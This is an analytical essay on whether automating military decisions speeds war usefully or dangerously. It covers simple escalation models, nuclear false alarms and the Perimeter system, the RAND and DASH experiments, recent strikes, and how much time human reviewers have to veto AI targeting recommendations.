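| Multiplier k | Size after five minutes, with a reply every 10 s | With a reply every 60 s | With a reply every 150 s |
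|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 2,600 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The violence grows if the multiplier, k, is above 1, and the speed of the replies determines whether people have time to stop it. At one reply every 150 seconds, they would have to stop an exchange not quite twice as violent as the first attack. When k is below 1, each reply is weaker than the attack that set it off, and faster replies end the exchange sooner. A force that wants fast replies therefore has good reason to keep k below 1.

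The two sides will probably have different multipliers, in which case only their product matters. If Red's multiplier is 1.3 and Blue's is 0.7, each round trip multiplies the violence by 0.91, so the exchange shrinks even though Red escalates. One side can therefore prevent a flash war without the other's consent, as long as the other isn't too aggressive. Participants in an expert wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion about unmanned vehicles in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, they thought American safety protocols would be worth having even if China didn't agree to them.

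The multiplier can exceed 1 even if neither side intends it to. Suppose both governments order replies at 0.9 times the force of the attack, but their sensors overestimate each attack by 40 per cent, perhaps by counting decoys as weapons. The effective multiplier is then 0.9 × 1.4, or 1.26, and after 30 replies the violence has grown about a thousandfold. Each government will believe that it has shown restraint and that the other is the aggressor.

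The model leaves out limits on supply. A side that began by firing one drone would be firing some 2,600 by the thirtieth reply, and few forces have that many ready in one place. Shortages of weapons would flatten the curve long before people intervened. The model also leaves out the sudden steps in real escalation, such as the first death or the first strike on a home country. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which governments build red lines into fleets of drones. The counterattacks are excessive, so each one crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

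The weapons do not have to be autonomous either. The US National Defense University's press published a fictional account of a two-hour war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange (NDU Press, 2018). In the story neither side deploys fully autonomous weapons, and each believes it is acting in self-defence. The story is not evidence, but it is consistent with the model. If officers approve every recommendation within seconds, k and the interval between replies stay the same.

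Either side could also build its own version of the exchange's safeguard. If Blue's software stopped after three replies, making six between the two sides, the violence would reach about five times the level of the first blow when k is 1.3. But Red may not stop, and Blue's commander would have to accept some losses while finding out.

### The fear of being struck first

In the strait, the danger comes after the first shot. Another argument is that fear of being attacked can cause the first shot. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

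Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blue loses 100 if it waits and Red attacks, 40 if Blue attacks first and the remains of Red's force hit back, and nothing if neither attacks. If p is the probability that Red is about to attack, Blue loses 100p on average by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it does better by attacking when p is above 40 per cent. Red makes the same calculation about Blue, so anything that makes Blue look more likely to attack makes Red more likely to attack, which raises Blue's estimate of p.

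Strategists call a situation stable when neither side gains by striking first. As Horowitz and colleagues recall, Schelling's condition for this was that neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

An automatic reply can make the situation better or worse, depending on whether it survives the first strike. If Red's launchers are hidden and will certainly fire back, Blue loses the full 100 by attacking first, so doing so is not worthwhile however likely a Red attack seems. If Red's launchers all stand on one airfield and Blue can destroy them before they react, Blue might lose only 10 by attacking first, so it does better to attack once p, the chance that Red will attack, passes 10 per cent. Red's automation has also raised p, because its software could misread a radar picture and fire without anyone in Red's government wanting war.

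Automation also makes small steps less useful. When people control the response, Blue can fire a warning shot and give Red time to consider it. If Blue expects Red's software to respond to a warning shot with a full-scale attack, firing one would bring the retaliation Blue would face for a real attack, without doing any damage to Red's forces. If Blue feels it must act, it is better off starting with a strike large enough to disable Red's launchers.

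Nuclear states may feel this pressure even if nobody automates a weapon. Countries rely on mobile missile launchers and submarines because an enemy can't find them all. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worried that faster analysis of sensor data could persuade countries that their nuclear forces were becoming easier to find. That fear alone could push them into drastic measures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, adds that a government may fear losing a fast conventional war before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, before any enemy missile has landed, or give local commanders authority to launch.

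Some evidence suggests that stability is less fragile than these arguments imply. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war between states, although accidents have often raised tensions. In a study for the US Air Force, RAND found that individual technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence but don't cause it. RAND also warned that the risk is greatest when several technologies combine to aggravate the traditional causes of such failures, and judged that this might happen in the next two decades.

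### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

The best-known attempt to watch automated forces escalate is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND report by Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020). Human players directed the forces of China, the United States and American allies in East Asia, whereas in some later games language models made the decisions. The game was set in a future where all these forces had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve.

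The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, retold the game move by move in December 2020. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

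China next blockaded Japan, but its AI sent only one destroyer to one port. The Americans could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some uncrewed ones. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, causing the first deaths of the conflict. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

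RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But the moves that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts look more like misunderstanding than a flash war. People chose to sink the submarine, and nothing in the account suggests that they had only seconds to decide. The trouble began when the Americans couldn't tell what a machine's strange blockade was meant to achieve, and it grew when China treated unmanned targets as low-stakes. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

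It is unclear whether leaders are generally quicker to use force when no crew is at risk, according to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026).

The game suggested that the most dangerous combination is machines making decisions while people are in the line of fire. China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its submarines, so machines made the confusing moves and people died in the response. Japan and the United States kept decisions with people and sent machines forward, which RAND considers less likely to escalate. But this arrangement also gave China the initiative, and the allies retreated. An advocate of the tempo argument could reasonably cite that result as evidence for delegating decisions to machines.

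One game can't show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the lone destroyer or stopped after the cargo ship sank, and RAND calls the work exploratory. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times with and without it. The think tank CSIS came closer to this in early 2023, when it ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying the level of AI that the players' rival had. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the level had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This counts against the idea that merely facing an AI-equipped rival makes people reckless. It is much weaker evidence about flash wars, because the trial examined how people choose a strategy, not how two automatic systems respond to each other.

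### Nuclear false alarms

Better evidence about machine errors in a crisis comes from the nuclear warning systems of the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Over the next few minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers.

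On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors themselves showed none. A failed 46-cent computer chip had been putting 2s in place of zeros in the missile count. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

In the most famous case, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles, with the highest level of confidence. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and said he had "a funny feeling in my gut", according to Horowitz and colleagues. He also thought a real attack would begin with far more than five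 missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

In these cases, people used the minutes they had to look for evidence beyond the alarm. The American officers compared it with data from other sensors, and Petrov compared it with what he knew about war plans. An automatic response to the first alarm would have skipped both checks. Software could have checked the other sensors, probably faster, but only if its designers had thought of doing so beforehand. Petrov's reasoning would have been much harder to write as a rule.

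These successes are weaker evidence for human judgement than they appear. No warning system has ever reported a real nuclear attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking would also have a perfect record. Petrov's estimate of the odds suggests that another officer could easily have decided differently.

The rarity of real attacks is a strong argument against automatic launch. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives only one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Then about one alarm in a thousand is real. Software that launched on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake, most likely in its first year or two. Designers could require confirmation from several sensors, but each extra check uses some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

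Advisory software can make a crisis worse too. In the years before Petrov's alarm, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength. It was meant to show the leadership when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched the leaders' existing fears, and the leaders took the program's output as confirmation. In the model's terms, VRYAN was a sensor that overestimated each American move. Soviet forces allegedly went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise in November 1983 because Moscow feared it was cover for a real attack.

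### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union also came closer than any other country is known to have come to an automatic nuclear reply. Accounts of the system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", differ in their details, and some former Soviet officials said that it never entered service. According to most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It then worked in four stages:

1. A network of sensors watched for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
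2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff.
3. If the line was dead and no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker.
4. Those officers could launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

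A person therefore stayed in the loop until the end, although that person might be a junior officer who had heard only that the leadership was probably dead.

The Soviet government didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter, even though a secret system seems useless as a deterrent. Former Soviet officers explained that it was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who sees an uncertain warning may feel that he must launch now or lose the chance. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, knowing that nothing will happen if the warning is false and that the missiles will still launch if it is true, even if he is killed.

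Perimeter offers the best case for automatic retaliation, and it fits Schelling's logic. It responds to explosions instead of warnings, so a reflection from a cloud wouldn't have triggered it. It also requires two things to go wrong at once. If, during a crisis, the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of mistakenly reporting an explosion and the line to Moscow has a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both is one in 100,000, provided they are independent. They may not be, because a single nuclear accident near a command centre could cause both. A conventional attack on communications would leave only the sensors and the officers in the bunker as safeguards.

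### Automation that gives people more time

Other forms of automation could make people less hasty with much less risk. In the model, a ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles has a multiplier close to zero. By stopping the first salvo, the gun also gives the captain time to ask who fired it and why, when he might otherwise feel that he had to fire back before losing his ship. In RAND's game, China reacted calmly to ships with fully autonomous missile defences, which suggests that rivals may not find such defences very provocative. But a country with very good missile defences might become more willing to attack, because it would expect to survive a weakened reply.

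Automation can make an order faster to carry out without rushing the decision to give it. If enemy missiles arrive in 30 minutes and preparing a launch takes 10, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Cutting preparation to 10 seconds gives them almost the full 30 minutes. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Russia and the United States, which pointed their missiles away from each other after the Cold War. Both were undoubtedly more comfortable doing so because they could reportedly restore the old targets in 10 seconds. But a mistaken order would pass through fewer steps where someone could catch it.

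Better sensors could also give earlier and more accurate warnings. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), an account of a RAND paper from the same year, reports that AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely and that the greater danger is AI that encourages people to take terrible risks. According to the RAND research, more accurate monitoring might reduce miscalculation, and AI might one day make fewer errors than people. The design of a display can matter as much as the sensor. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Petrov would have been under less pressure to believe the warning if his screen had reported a "flash", which is what the satellite measured, instead of a "launch".

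A few writers want to go much further. Klare (2020), in a commentary for Common Dreams, warns that hypersonic missiles could cut the time for assessing an attack from as much as 30 minutes to as little as five. He quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who concluded that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" to direct its nuclear forces. The deadline is real, but five minutes is also too short to find out why an automatic launch system has reported an attack. A force that can survive the attack, such as submarines at sea, removes the deadline without automating the launch.

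Some governments might automate nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. An automatic launch system could have the same effect, since it removes the person who might lose their nerve. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that the opponent can't see software. If a government automates its launch decision but can't prove that it has, it gives up control without its opponent knowing, like a driver who removes the steering wheel where the other driver can't see.

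*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automated nuclear threats would frighten people. British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. There was also some evidence, though inconsistent, that an automated threat worked better than one a person would carry out. Members of the public given an automated threat were more supportive of military spending than those given a vague one, and more likely to expect an accidental launch than those given a non-automated one. The politicians showed no such increase in fear of accidents. These answers are an uncertain guide to what a cabinet would do in a real invasion, but they suggest that a reckless government could see some advantage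 in automation.

The Texas National Security Review article gives reasons to expect most governments to resist automating their responses. Armed forces want weapons that work and test them heavily, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. According to the article, the countries most confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack will probably take the fewest risks with AI. Countries that doubt their forces would survive have more reason to automate. Chinese officials, for example, reportedly worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, partly because they consider their early-warning systems inadequate. Such a government would rely on the same poor sensors both to trigger an automatic response and to help its officers decide whether to stop it.

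## How often decision speed matters

Advocates of delegation and critics who fear a flash war agree that fighting will often be too fast for people to make the decisions. Sceptics of this claim accept that a ship's gun has to fire by itself, but they think most military decisions leave time for a person to decide, and that most of the delay comes from other work, such as finding the target and flying to it.

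### What removing a decision gains

Suppose a kill chain takes T minutes from finding a target to hitting it, and an officer's decision takes d of those minutes. If software removes her decision and changes nothing else, the chain becomes T/(T − d) times as fast. Removing a 10-minute decision from a 60-minute chain makes it 1.2 times as fast, while removing a 50-minute decision makes it six times as fast. A claim that software decides a hundred times faster than a person therefore means little unless we know how long the rest of the chain takes. Cutting the 10-minute decision to 6 seconds would still leave a chain of just over 50 minutes.

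A faster chain changes the outcome only for targets that would have escaped during the time saved. A rocket launcher that drives away after 55 minutes escapes a 60-minute chain but not a 50-minute one. The time saved makes no difference for a launcher that leaves after 20 minutes, which escapes both, or for a bridge, which cannot move. Suppose launchers stay in place for anything up to 120 minutes, with every length of stay equally likely. Removing a 10-minute decision from the 60-minute chain then catches about another 8 per cent of launchers (10 in 120), while removing a 50-minute decision catches about another 42 per cent. The commander has to weigh those extra launchers against the mistakes that the officer making the decision would have caught.

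Supporters of the tempo argument would answer that the benefit builds up over many cycles. An article in Breaking Defense describes the side with the faster cycle as able to "lap the slower decision-makers". But acting sooner helps only if a side understands the situation. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that emphasizing rapid action could worsen the effects of poor observation and orientation. For example, if Blue's sensors mistake decoys for launchers, doubling its rate of strikes will use up its missiles in half the time.

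War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, similarly warns that the rush to act first may dismantle the decision model that gave American forces their advantage. A speaker at a US Air Force workshop was less sure. According to the National Academies, he suggested that the future art of command may lie in knowing when to move quickly and when to move slowly, but acknowledged that faster could be better if the feedback came at the right level.

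### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) uses economics to argue that AI makes people more important in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay first set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, roughly matching Boyd's four steps. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, such as working out from a blurred image that a vehicle is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many to justify destroying that launcher.

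Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. A headquarters that used to receive ten possible targets a day and now receives 1,000 has far more judgements to make, unless somebody can write one rule that covers them all.

People can sometimes specify in advance what to do in each situation. One judgement can then govern thousands of cases, and a machine can carry it out. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works best with plentiful data and clear goals, as in logistics. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous, because the software may fire at civilians or friendly troops while following its instructions exactly. Intelligence work and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgements, so people should use machines to help but make the decisions themselves. Strategy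 and command usually have poor data and disputed goals, and are best left to people.

A missile flying towards a warship falls in the first group, since the radar data are good and everyone on board wants it destroyed. The framework therefore supports the oldest cases of delegation, but it gives much less support to hyperwar. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy who can't beat the software at its task to change the task, for instance by feeding it false data or using disinformation to divide an alliance. Wars might then become longer and less decisive, even if each strike is fast.

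They also point out that earlier automation more often moved people to other jobs than removed them. Guided weapons let smaller forces do the work of large ones, but those forces needed larger headquarters to interpret information and coordinate. A later article in the same debate, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), predicts that armies that adopt AI will add formal procedures to make it work, and warns that the administration could become unmanageable.

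The weakness of this argument is that a decision may need human judgement but leave no time for it. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and the soldier on guard has four seconds to react. The driver may be a bomber, or someone whose brakes have failed. The data are poor and the judgement is hard, so by this reasoning a person should decide, but four seconds is barely enough time to judge. The army's best answer is probably to give the soldier more time by putting barriers and warning signs further up the road. Where it can't do that, Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework gives reasons to expect both a person and a machine to do badly, but no way to tell which will do worse.

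### Strategic decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will push armed forces to let AI control fast actions such as missile guidance, because a force that refuses may lose. He argues that the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, which are less urgent, have higher stakes and often lack an agreed measure of success. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options. A leader who chooses among them gets most of the benefit without giving up control.

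The kill chain formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the leader's choice slows the process. If she spends one day choosing a plan that takes another 29 days to carry out, leaving the choice to software would make the whole process only about 1.03 times as fast (30/29). A slightly better plan would easily be worth more than that speedup.

A strategy that people develop slowly can also include fast responses. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades but provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. He thinks surprises that call for a wholly new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have had good AI advice beforehand. Handing AI each higher level of decision would bring leaders more risk for less benefit, so he expects them to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

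He has two fallbacks for emergencies, both weaker than his main argument. A leader short of time could glance at the list and make a "quick, gut choice", but someone who picks in ten seconds from a list that software wrote adds little judgement. Leaders could also approve strategies that allow for "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". If software uses that flexibility, though, they have in effect delegated the strategic decision after all.

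Other writers doubted that competition would be so mild. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, suspected that systems which only advise would be less effective than agents, and that people would therefore eventually feel pressure to build agents. He said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. A contributor to *Drexler on AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that competition could lead people to push for unsafe systems and called military AI an especially risky case. A government that fears falling behind might hand over a decision to AI even if this saved only one day in 30. That fear would be a reason to expect leaders to make the mistake, even if Drexler is right that they would gain little by it.

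A more serious objection is that many fast tactical choices can together have a strategic effect. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps, who wrote about the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose actions in a politically complicated place affect the whole war. Software can also affect a war in this way. Suppose automatic defences fire 1,000 times during a conflict, and each shot has an independent one in 1,000 chance of hitting something that brings another country into the war, such as a neutral airliner. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

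Tactical choices can also add up to a larger commitment even when none of them is a mistake. Suppose a port has 300 interceptors and its software fires 30 every night at cheap drones. Each shot may be justified, but after ten nights the commander has no interceptors left and may have to abandon the port. She can prevent this by checking the stock each morning and ordering the software to keep a reserve, which is the kind of control Drexler has in mind. She can't do this if the choices accumulate within minutes, as in the model of a flash war, where 30 blows landed before anyone could intervene. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if leaders can review the combined effect of these choices before it commits them to a course of action.

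### How much time commanders have

The time available for a military decision ranges from a fraction of a second to years. In the table below, the one-hour figure for a battle-management problem comes from an exercise described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

| Decision | Time available | Can a person decide? | Source |
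|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an anti-tank rocket launched from 100 metres away | About 0.5 seconds | No | Invented figures used earlier; SIPRI confirms that the reaction time is very short |
| Fire at a sea-skimming missile | 13 to 65 seconds | For one missile, but not always for a salvo | Calculation for the warship |
| Assess a warning of nuclear attack | 5 to 30 minutes | Yes, with little time to check the warning | Klare |
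| Solve a battle-management problem in an exercise | 1 hour | Yes | Breaking Defense |
| Repair a newly disclosed software flaw before an attacker uses it | Less than a day on average | Yes, if the rest of the work is quick | The Cipher Brief |
| Change the aims of an air campaign | Days or weeks | Yes | Harper, whose figures for Iran cover 38 days |
| Revise nuclear strategy | Years | Yes | Drexler |

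The entry for an air campaign is the least precise, because a campaign's length is only an upper limit on the time available to change its aims. A sudden ceasefire offer, for example, might need an answer the same day.

None of these sources includes a count of real decisions in each row, and a simple count would be misleading anyway. Suppose a base's gun fires at 99 mortar shells in one night, and the commander makes one decision, to attack the village the shells came from. In that case 99 per cent of the night's decisions were too fast for a person, but the commander's decision could kill far more people. If we compare kinds of decision instead, only those in the first row of the table are clearly too fast for a person, along with those in the second row when several missiles arrive together. That supports the sceptics, although the table is a small selection and leaves out work such as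 jamming, where the time to decide may also be very short.

A heavy workload can force quick decisions even when no single problem requires one. An officer who would have an hour to handle one problem has only two minutes for each if 30 arrive in that hour.

Paul Scharre, the analyst who warns of flash wars, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that war could eventually become too fast for people to manage, though he thought this might take several decades.

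### The Air Force's planning experiments

In three 2025 experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force measured how much time AI saves. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a sevenfold increase in planning speed in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

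In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software finished about 120 times sooner and, because it produced more plans, was about 400 times as fast per plan.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An officer could easily miss such an error because the plan looks sensible. Claude partly blamed the two-week limit, and he expected that a person would need to check the plans for the foreseeable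 future.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and mentions a case where a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true if the human staff made mistakes about as often as the software.

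But at the same error rate, generating more solutions produces more errors. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be bad, and an officer checking all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so her decision would depend on the ranking as well as the solutions themselves.

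The problems in DASH-3, held in September, were harder, such as protecting a drifting, disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the machines generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best system's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent for the human plans. These results suggest that fast planning need not be careless.

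However, the comparison was not entirely fair to the people. It set the best of several machines against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment team, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents shortly before the exercise, and people forgot parts of them. The company with the best result had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand.

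Another reason for caution about the 97 per cent figure is that the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused the bad plan Claude cited from DASH-2. Staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The Air Force also evaluated the plans itself, and Henley wrote the official account for one of its public affairs offices. Nobody outside the service appears to have checked the scores.

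Even if the scores are right, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. If every step took 19 minutes, a figure assumed here for simplicity, the whole process would take 247 minutes. Cutting one step to a minute would reduce the total to 229 minutes, making the process about 1.08 times as fast. The Air Force could also automate the other 12 steps, but none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

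The experiment also fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement. The briefing documents included the commander's intent (what the operation should achieve) along with data on missiles and jammers. People had therefore already supplied much of the judgement, and the machines produced plans for achieving that intent. If a commander has an hour for the problem, receiving good plans after one minute instead of 19 leaves 18 more minutes to choose among them. This supports using the software as an adviser, but gives no reason to let it launch the attack.

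### The pace of targeting in Iran

The 2026 war against Iran provides figures from actual combat, though they are less precise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. The paper relies on Manson (2026) for this claim, so it is not independent evidence.

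By this description, the software saved time mainly before the decision, by collecting and delivering information, and commanders still decided. Suppose a chain used to take ten hours, including ten minutes for the commander's decision, and now takes 30 minutes, including the same ten. It is 20 times as fast with the commander still in it. Removing her would now make it 1.5 times as fast, whereas before it would have made it only about 2 per cent faster. Success with advisory software can therefore strengthen the case for autonomy, even though a person was still making the decisions.

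It is also hard to tell how many strikes needed this pace. By the official figures, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, so they averaged about 324 a day after the first. The first day was about three times as busy, but planners had probably prepared many of its targets beforehand. A mobile launcher that has just appeared may well need a decision in minutes, unlike a target chosen a month before the war, but the totals don't separate the two.

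The number of targets struck also doesn't measure success, because it rises by one whether a strike destroys a missile factory, an empty shed or, as in the attack on Minab, a school. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticises a model of war that puts efficiency above everything else, because it risks neglecting whether the violence achieves anything.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

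The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case of a drone whose software chose what to hit, but the need for fast decisions does not explain it well. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to his Ukrainian sources, operators chose the station and the software picked the object to hit, most likely a propane tank, but the drone never reached it. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people.

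The onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could examine the terrain images that guided the drone and the code that listed its target types. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality".

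Because a petrol station doesn't move, the operators could have taken a week to choose it and marked the exact tank on a satellite photograph. Russia was already attacking petrol stations across Ukraine that summer, and the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* describes a strike three days earlier, on 3 July, by a much larger Geran drone. Steering in the last few seconds of a dive has to be fast, but software can steer towards a target that a person has already chosen, as Kramer notes both sides' earlier drones did.

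Jamming explains much of the design better than the need for fast decisions does. The drone had no antenna, so there was no radio link for Ukraine to jam, and if satellite navigation failed it could find its way by comparing the ground with stored images. It also needed no pilot during the flight, and pilots have become prime targets. A fibre-optic cable would also resist jamming, but the drone would still need a pilot.

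Yet jamming doesn't explain why the software, rather than a person, chose the object. As Outlook India points out, a drone can resist jamming and navigate by itself while a person still selects the target. The Russian operators could have loaded a picture of one tank instead of training the software to recognise tanks in general. Training it on a general category is more convenient, because operators don't need a recent photograph of each site and can reuse the software elsewhere. Russia may also have been testing the technology. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres in the city, though nobody knew why it chose those targets.

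Ukraine has also tested systems that select their own targets, but a person still chooses the targets for its new interceptor drones. The interceptors chase attack drones already on their way, so their operators must decide before those drones arrive. If lack of time were the main reason for letting software choose targets, the interceptors would be the more likely of the two weapons to use software that way.

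## Whether a person with a veto still decides

Supporters of delegation and defenders of human control agree that an officer's approval adds little but delay if she doesn't have time to check the software's recommendation. Supporters of delegation conclude that the force should drop the approval step, while defenders of human control want it to slow down or employ more reviewers so that officers have time to check.

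### How long each target gets

A day has 86,400 seconds. If r reviewers are on duty around the clock and the software makes n recommendations that day, each recommendation gets 86,400 × r/n seconds of one person's time.

| Recommendations in 24 hours | Reviewers always on duty | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 864 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10 | 86 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2 | 17 seconds |

A reviewer with 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes, can open a recent satellite image, look at the neighbouring buildings and ring an analyst. With 86 seconds she can read a summary of the file, and with 17 seconds she can notice an obvious error, such as coordinates that are in the sea.

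An army can give reviewers more time for each recommendation by adding staff. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations a day would take 70 reviewers on duty at once, or at least 210 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about a tenth of the staff of the Iraq war targeting cell that Maven's users matched in exercises, so the force could assign some of the people it no longer needs for targeting to review recommendations.

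The effect of a shortage of reviewers also depends on what happens when nobody responds. Suppose a proper look takes 60 seconds, so two reviewers can handle 2,880 of the 10,000 recommendations. If the software needs approval, the other 7,120 attacks wait. If it acts unless somebody vetoes, they go ahead without anyone looking at them.

Even a reviewer with enough time to check a machine's output may accept it without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

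More accurate software can make this worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, so 20 get through. An upgrade halves the mistakes to 25, but she comes to trust the software and catches only 10 per cent, so 22 or 23 get through. These numbers are invented, but Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Upgrading can still be worthwhile if the software improves enough. If the upgrade had cut the mistakes to ten, only nine would have got through even with the less attentive reviewer.

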